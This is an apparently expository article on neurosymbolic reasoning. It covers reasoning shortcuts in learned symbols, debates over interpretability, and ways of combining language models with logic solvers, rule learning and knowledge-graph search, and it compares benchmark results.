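| On the road | Intended symbols | Swapped symbols | Merged symbols |
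|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | None |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light |

In total, 27 networks never make a mistake in training, and only one of them uses both symbols correctly. An empty road must produce no symbols, or the car would stop for nothing. Each of the other three situations must produce "red light", "pedestrian" or both, and any of these choices works, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

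With merged symbols, the network labels pedestrians as red lights. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation is that the light was red. The system did apply a readable, sensible rule, but the explanation is false. The error becomes dangerous if someone gives the network a new rule that lets the car ignore red lights in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians. The car would then drive on when it met a pedestrian, because the network would label the pedestrian as a red light.

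Training on both rules from the start would help. In emergencies, the correct decision depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, so the network has to get that symbol right. It must then also get "red light" right when there is no pedestrian. When there is a pedestrian, the network can still either include or omit "red light" in each of two cases, when the light is red and when it isn't, so 4 of the 27 networks remain.

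Training data that covers more combinations of inputs can also remove shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses the example of digit addition, where images of a 3 and a 2 are labelled with their sum, 5. If 3 and 2 only occurred together, a network could read them as 4 and 1. An example with two 3s and the sum 6 would rule this out, because reading each 3 as a 4 would give 8. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which are ways to exchange symbols without violating any constraint, as in the simple case of the swapped symbols in the driving example.

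*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P, without learning anything about Q. The risk is greatest when rules provide most of the training signal and there are few labelled examples.

These errors are difficult to detect because a model that makes them can still be accurate on the training data, and often on similar test data. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) argues that, in general, one can't identify the correct meanings from final answers alone. The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, for instance by marking the pedestrians in a set of images, but one reason for learning from final answers was to avoid that work. Marconato and colleagues review many alternatives, such as changing the rules or training on several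 tasks, and conclude that nobody yet has an effective method that requires little labelling.

NTPs have less of this problem on an ordinary knowledge base, where the facts are already given as symbols. The problem returns when a system has to extract facts from text, as Scallop's mistake about Benjamin and Timothy showed.

### How much do the labels explain?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, based a general objection on this gap between names and meanings in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He starts from a textbook diagram in which the season influences rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet. The program that uses the diagram ignores the words in it, and the same program could model how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. Replacing the words with random strings doesn't change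 the calculation, but the diagram no longer looks easy to interpret.

For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what a part of a model corresponds to in the world. Labelling a node "tree" in a logical model does not prove that the node responds to trees, and checking whether it does is the same task as checking what a neuron in a neural network responds to. He suggests that deep learning has an advantage here, because nobody assumes they already understand an unlabelled neuron.

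The Kinship benchmark is close to the experiment Wentworth describes, because its terms are anonymous. A reader can't judge whether `term15(X, Y) :- term5(Y, X)` is true, which supports his point. But the reader can still see that whenever term5 holds from one person to another, the rule implies that term15 holds in the opposite direction, and can work out which conclusion would lose this support if a particular term5 fact were deleted. A reader can't do this with ComplEx's vectors, even when every predicate has its proper name. Wentworth's argument is strongest for symbols that a network learns to recognize, as in the driving example, and weaker for facts that people recorded using words in their normal sense.

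Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of models that are interpretable from the start. In 2019 she argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Her reason was that an explanation will sometimes mislead unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case the black box is unnecessary. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions.

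The results on Neural LP and DRUM support Rudin's first argument, since the rules extracted afterwards missed most of the predictions, while the restricted models have rules that account for all of theirs. The accuracy results are mixed. Rudin and Wentworth disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wentworth is concerned about symbols whose connection to the world nobody has checked, but Rudin's examples mostly use features that people have measured and named, so there is little doubt about what the symbols mean.

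One reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong, because a model's size also affects how interpretable it is. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the first can reasonably be called more interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, nobody could understand either model.

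A commenter on another post, *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, is pessimistic about making neural networks more like symbolic programs during training. The commenter expects light pressure to leave the network about as messy as before and strong pressure to severely damage its performance. For example, they estimate that making a network sparse enough to be useful for interpretation, with most of its connections removed, makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The loss was much smaller for MMDRUM, whose faithful rules lowered F1 by between 1 and 13 points on the three large knowledge graphs, but it learned chains of at most two hops.

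## What changes when a language model supplies the rules or the search?

A modern language model has learned from text both the rule about grandfathers and that "grandpa" means "grandfather", so nobody needs to supply either. Researchers have combined such models with symbolic reasoning in four main ways, each leaving a different part of the work to the model. Suppose someone asks, "Abe's boy Homer has a son called Bart. Is Abe Bart's grandpa?"

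- The model can translate the text into logic. It writes `fatherOf(Abe, Homer)`, `fatherOf(Homer, Bart)`, a rule about grandfathers and the query `grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart)`. A solver, which is a program that proves or refutes logical statements, does the rest.
- The model can take the steps inside a symbolic search. A backward-chaining program starts from the sentence "Abe is Bart's grandfather". The model splits it into "Abe is Homer's father" and "Homer is Bart's father", and the program looks for each of these in a store of trusted sentences.
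- The model can write rules for a knowledge base. It sees the names of the predicates and writes the grandfather rule once, and an ordinary rule engine applies the rule to every family.
- Researchers can train the model on paths from a knowledge graph, such as the path from Abe through Homer to Bart. The trained model then answers in ordinary text, without a solver or a graph.

### Translating the question for a solver

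Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, are the best-known translation systems. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), Logic-LM uses different formal languages for different tasks, while LINC translates each problem several times and takes the majority answer. Logic-LM also sends the solver's error messages back to the model, which corrects its translation.

The usual baseline is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. *SymbolLKG* (2026) lists scores for Logic-LM and chain of thought that match those originally published for GPT-4. Logic-LM scored higher on four of five benchmarks, including ProofWriter (79.7% to 68.1%), but lower on PrOntoQA (83.2% to 98.8%), where chain of thought left little room for improvement.

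Translation removes several old limits. The input can be plain text, and nobody has to supply templates because the model can write rules of any shape. These include rules with "not", which rule learners such as DRUM and AnyBURL don't produce. The search is also fast because the solver matches symbols exactly, as Prolog does.

But exact matching brings back the grandpa problem, because the model may write `grandpaOf` in the query and `grandfatherOf` in the rule. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives a similar example with "like" and "likes", and lists other typical mistakes: a missing bracket, a dropped "for all", or a premise that isn't in the text.

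Even a careful translation involves choices. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three versions of "Every student passed some exam". The first uses a single predicate, passedSomeExam, the second links each student to a particular exam, and the third adds a grade. All three are acceptable for that sentence, but the single predicate can't express a later sentence about which exam a student passed. Brunello and colleagues also point out that checking final answers doesn't catch every bad translation, because wrong formulas sometimes lead to the right answer.

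A solver also lacks any knowledge that the text leaves unstated. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on EntailmentBank, whose science questions require combining several facts. A chain of thought got 81.8% right and translation into Prolog only 27.4%, partly because the programs left out rules that a human reader would take for granted. The solver did better on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, where it can try many combinations. A chain of thought solved 28.2% of these, while translation into Python with a constraint solver solved 71.7% with a worked example in the prompt and 38.1% without one. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem requires a lot of search and little unstated knowledge.

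Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, repeated such comparisons on five recent models, most of them small, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems, and a program generated the ProofWriter problems. The ProverQA problems take six to nine steps. In these three datasets, a statement can be true, false or uncertain, while PrOntoQA has only two answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

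| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 | 100.0 |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 100.0 |
| Canoğlu and Qara's system | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 100.0 |

Translating the whole problem works very well on ProofWriter, where the sentences are simple and regular, but it is less accurate than a chain of thought on FOLIO, where the wording is more natural. The prompts asked for only a short chain of thought, so this comparison may understate what the models can do alone.

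Newer methods produce fewer malformed translations. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) describes one that builds each formula as a tree from the top down, so nearly every formula follows the rules of the language. Adding it to Logic-LM raised accuracy by 31%, but well-formed formulas can still mean the wrong thing.

Whether a solver reduces computation depends on the alternative. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) compared translating each problem once for a solver with majority voting over repeated answers. On 120 ordering problems, the solver version was right 98.3% of the time with one call to the model, while voting was right 70.0% of the time with five. On 60 puzzles from a public benchmark, the solver version scored 96.7% to voting's 86.7% and used about half as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Answering directly still took less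 computation than using the solver in the ordering tests with one of the models, Gemma.

### Checking one step at a time

In Canoğlu and Qara's own system, the model first proposes a list of steps, each with the premises or earlier steps that support it, and gives a verdict on the statement. The system then translates each step separately, rather than relying on a single translation, and a theorem prover checks whether the step's conclusion follows from its supports. The system keeps a verdict of "true" or "false". If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the steps that passed.

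The models' individual steps were mostly sound, and 93% passed the check. The main problem was stopping too soon. On ProverQA, the models answered "uncertain" for 47.4% of the statements that were true or false, usually after valid chains about half as long as the successful ones. In most of these cases, the prover only had to continue the search. Running the prover on the original premises alone recovered most of the accuracy gain, so the checked steps mattered less than the prover itself.

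Across the four benchmarks, the prover replaced 378 "uncertain" verdicts, and 326 of the new verdicts were right. Of the 52 wrong ones, 41 came from contradictory translations. For example, the system might translate an exclusive "either … or" as one that allows both options. If this makes the premises contradict each other, a prover can derive any statement and its negation from them. Checking the premises for consistency first would catch such cases.

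*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) handles contradictions by giving each translated statement a weight, which can reflect how confident the model was when writing it. If the statements conflict, the solver keeps the consistent subset with the greatest total weight. With DeepSeek-R1, this method reached 98.9% accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 89.0% for Logic-LM and 72.5% for a chain of thought. But the experiment capped answers at 1,000 tokens, which severely handicaps a model trained to reason at length.

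Checking every step also takes a lot of computation. Canoğlu and Qara's models proposed an average of 4.4 steps per problem on the three harder benchmarks, and each step needs a separate translation and prover run.

### Letting the model take the steps

*NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) avoids translation by running backward chaining on ordinary sentences. Its Prolog program can prove a sentence either by finding a stored fact that implies it or by having a language model split it into two sentences and then proving those. Other networks check whether the two sentences together imply the original. NELLIE gives a proof the score of its weakest step, as the neural theorem prover (NTP) does.

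NELLIE needs no written rules, only a store of about 9,000 science facts. LAMBADA, a similar system from 2023, needs people to supply the rules and works with only one or two dozen facts. People can also add knowledge to NELLIE easily, since a new fact is just another sentence. Adding a set of everyday facts raised its accuracy on a different science test by 11 to 12 points.

The search is still slow. Each attempt to split a sentence produces about 100 candidates, and the researchers allowed three minutes for each possible answer, or up to twelve minutes for a question with four options. NELLIE answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for an earlier proof-building system of the same size. It answered 60.4% of the harder ones correctly. The questions come from ARC, a school science test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 96% of ARC's harder questions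 correctly without any proof search, so the reason to use a system like NELLIE today would be its proofs rather than its accuracy.

NELLIE's characteristic mistake is to generate a bad rule. In one published proof, planting a tree harms an ecosystem because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm ecosystems. Both facts are acceptable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proofs of correct answers and found reasoning errors in 11. NLProlog matched the wrong names, while NELLIE more often combines sentences incorrectly. When NELLIE gave a wrong answer, though, the more common reason was that it found no proof of the right answer.

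### Searching a knowledge graph with help from people

*NeuroSymActive* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies guided search to questions in English about Freebase. The system predicts how many hops a question needs, then estimates which links would most reduce its uncertainty about the answer. Learned rules score each partial path for plausibility, and a tree search extends the most promising paths. The system compresses the result into a few vectors and feeds them to a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which writes the answer. When uncertain, the system can query a person, for instance about whether a certain relation matters to the question.

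WebQSP questions need up to two hops and ComplexWebQuestions up to four. The table gives the percentage of questions whose top answer was correct. LightPROF is an earlier system that also feeds graph paths to a language model.

| System, all with Llama 3 8B | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 66.8 | 48.9 |
| LightPROF | 83.8 | 59.3 |
| NeuroSymActive with human help | 87.1 | 62.5 |
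| NeuroSymActive without human help | 80.9 | not reported |

NeuroSymActive's reported lead over LightPROF depends on human help. Its best result on WebQSP used about 5,200 human answers, and without them it fell below LightPROF. The learned rules also contribute, since replacing them with fixed rules lowered the score from 87.1% to 83.9%.

On the WebQSP evaluation, NeuroSymActive used about 338,000 tokens, while StructGPT, which sends facts from the graph to ChatGPT as text, used nearly 25 million. The difference in running time was smaller, at 65 minutes compared with 102, presumably because the search itself takes time. These figures don't include the human help.

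A readable path doesn't guarantee that the language model's answer comes from it. In 26% of its wrong answers on WebQSP, the system had found a valid path, but the language model still answered incorrectly. When the model was asked who directed the sequel to *The Matrix*, its answer included James Cameron as well as the Wachowskis.

The paper's showcase example is wrong. The question asks for Bruce Willis films by a director born in Germany, and Fu and colleagues count *Die Hard* and *The Fifth Element* as correct. But John McTiernan, who directed *Die Hard*, was born in the United States, and Luc Besson, who directed *The Fifth Element*, was born in France. In the published reasoning, a person confirms that the director's nationality is relevant, but nobody seems to have checked the nationality.

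### Asking the model for rules

ChatRule (Luo et al., 2023) is an early system that has a language model write rules for a knowledge graph. Like AnyBURL, it samples paths from the graph, but it shows them to the model as examples and asks for general rules. It then ranks the rules by how well they fit the known facts.

Unlike a method that only counts, a language model can use the meanings of predicate names. It can propose the grandfather rule after a handful of examples, and nobody has to write a template. Answering questions also takes little compute, because the language model isn't needed once the rules exist. NELLIE, by contrast, has to run its language model for every new goal.

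When a language model writes the rules, the new danger is that a rule can sound right but be wrong. For example, a model could easily write the rule that people speak all the official languages of their country, which is wrong for many Swiss people. A model can also put a relation's arguments in the wrong order, since the name `parentOf` doesn't show whether the parent comes first. Counting how often a rule holds in the knowledge base catches such errors if there are enough relevant facts. But the same check ranks a rule low if the facts don't yet support it, and outside knowledge would be most useful for such rules.

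Public benchmarks probably overstate how well this approach works, because a language model may have seen much of the content of FB15k-237 and WN18RR in training. The Kinship benchmark would be a fairer test of reasoning, since its predicates are anonymous and a model would have to work from the examples.

### Training the model on paths

The fourth design puts the graph's knowledge into the model itself. For *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha had a language model extract facts from a 2013 neuroscience textbook and kept only those that two other models accepted. Another network proposed more links, which went through the same check. The final graph had 19,755 facts.

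The researchers then turned paths in the graph into multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on one- and two-hop questions, and tested it on three-, four- and five-hop questions, with 1,000 of each.

| Model | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| After training on worked examples | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
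| After reinforcement learning as well | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The 4.7-point lead over a much larger model is too big to be chance, but the test favours the trained model. The training and test questions come from the same graph, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in the same format. If each of the 13,919 one-hop training questions covers a different fact, together they cover 70% of the graph. So the model had probably seen most of the links in a test path, though never the whole path as a question. If the graph contains an error, the trained model can learn it and gain a mark for repeating it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro loses a mark for answering correctly. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that similar training would probably help a frontier model too, and that they haven't tested knowledge from outside the textbook.

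The decline in accuracy with question length would be better evidence of reasoning, because the model never trained on questions longer than two hops. Its accuracy fell by 2.7 points between three and five hops, compared with 4.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with 1,000 questions at each length, the 2-point difference between these declines could easily be chance.

This design needs no search at question time, but it no longer produces a proof. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for a correct answer and for mentioning the concepts on the path, but did not check whether the written steps followed from each other. In the paper's example, the path runs from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement. The model picks the right option mainly by ruling out the other three, and its reasoning never mentions interneurons or the cerebellum.

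The trained model also confuses similar things, such as two types of glutamate receptor. An NTP can make the same kind of mistake, but its proof would show the match and its score. Correcting a fact is also harder, because changing the graph doesn't affect the model until someone retrains it.

### Do stronger models still need the symbolic part?

Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that making neural networks larger will not be enough. They contend that networks struggle to combine learned pieces in new ways, can't easily take in expert knowledge, and fail on data unlike their training data. They also object that a network outputs probabilities, so it can always assign some probability to an answer that breaks a rule. In their view, reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it. They think symbolic components are probably necessary for progress,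 though not sufficient.

Much of their evidence about language models comes from studies published between 2022 and 2025. In one of these, a 2025 Apple study, reasoning models failed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became large enough. Critics soon replied that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution and that some solutions were longer than the models could write. Newer models have also done well on large instances of simpler tasks. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on synthetic problems such as finding the majority value in a list. With reasoning switched on, the model was nearly perfect at every size, and its token use grew only in proportion to problem size.

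Mathematics provides stronger evidence against them. Belle and Marcus point to AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind systems that combine neural networks with formal proof. In 2024 these solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal languages, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of six within the contest's time limit, working entirely in ordinary language, without the symbolic part that had seemed essential.

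Multi-hop benchmarks show the same trend, although models still make errors. When Wang and colleagues asked for answers without written reasoning, GPT-4o solved 52.5% of the ProofWriter problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79.5%. A chain of thought raised GPT-5.4 to 87.1%, still below the 98.9% that the much older DeepSeek-R1 reached with a solver, but the 1,000-token cap applied to GPT-5.4 as well. On FOLIO, GPT-5.4 scored 74.5% with a chain of thought, though some of the missing points may be due to flawed problems. The LINC paper reported errors in 22 of the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set.

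None of these solver comparisons tested a frontier model with unlimited room to reason, so they don't show whether a solver would still make such a model more accurate. At least some models still struggle with long chains of family relations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57% on the longest CLUTRR puzzles, which a rule engine solves with very little computation.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Belle and Marcus count a language model that runs code as neuro-symbolic, and so do Chiatti and colleagues. By that definition, nearly every leading AI product supports their case, including those whose progress came mostly from larger models and more training. Their point about guarantees holds up better than their point about ability, because a model that is right 99% of the time offers no way to tell which 1% of its answers are wrong.

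### What does a proof add to a written chain of thought?

A person can also read the steps in a chain of thought, but checking them takes judgment because they are in ordinary language, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. When a solver produces the answer, the proof is the actual derivation, and a simple program can check every step.

That check begins only after the translation, so it shows only that the conclusion follows from the formulas the prover received. In the grandfather question, "Abe's boy" could mean an employee, but if the model has written `fatherOf(Abe, Homer)`, the proof that Abe is Bart's grandfather is valid either way. A person still has to compare the formulas with the text, but this is much less work than following a whole search. FOLIO problems, for instance, have about five premises on average.

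The steps in a model's reasoning can also all pass a check without proving its answer. On ProverQA, when every step passed Canoğlu and Qara's prover, the model's own verdict was still wrong 35% of the time, usually because the steps stopped before they reached the statement in question. Failed steps were still a useful warning. On ProofWriter, verdicts were right 91.3% of the time when all the steps passed and 65.5% when only some did.

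A proof also doesn't explain why the system searched where it did. Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof can guarantee a proof is correct but can't explain why it proposed a particular intermediate result. This matters to someone who wants to predict what the system will do next, but not to someone who only wants to know whether an answer follows from the stated facts.

If models came to solve hard problems without writing out their steps, their written reasoning would become a less reliable alternative to proofs. A solver would still have to derive its answer from the formulas it receives, but a model could do much of the reasoning before writing those formulas. If the model wrote `grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart)` as a premise, the proof would have one step and no grandfather rule, and a reader could notice this only by comparing the premise with the text.
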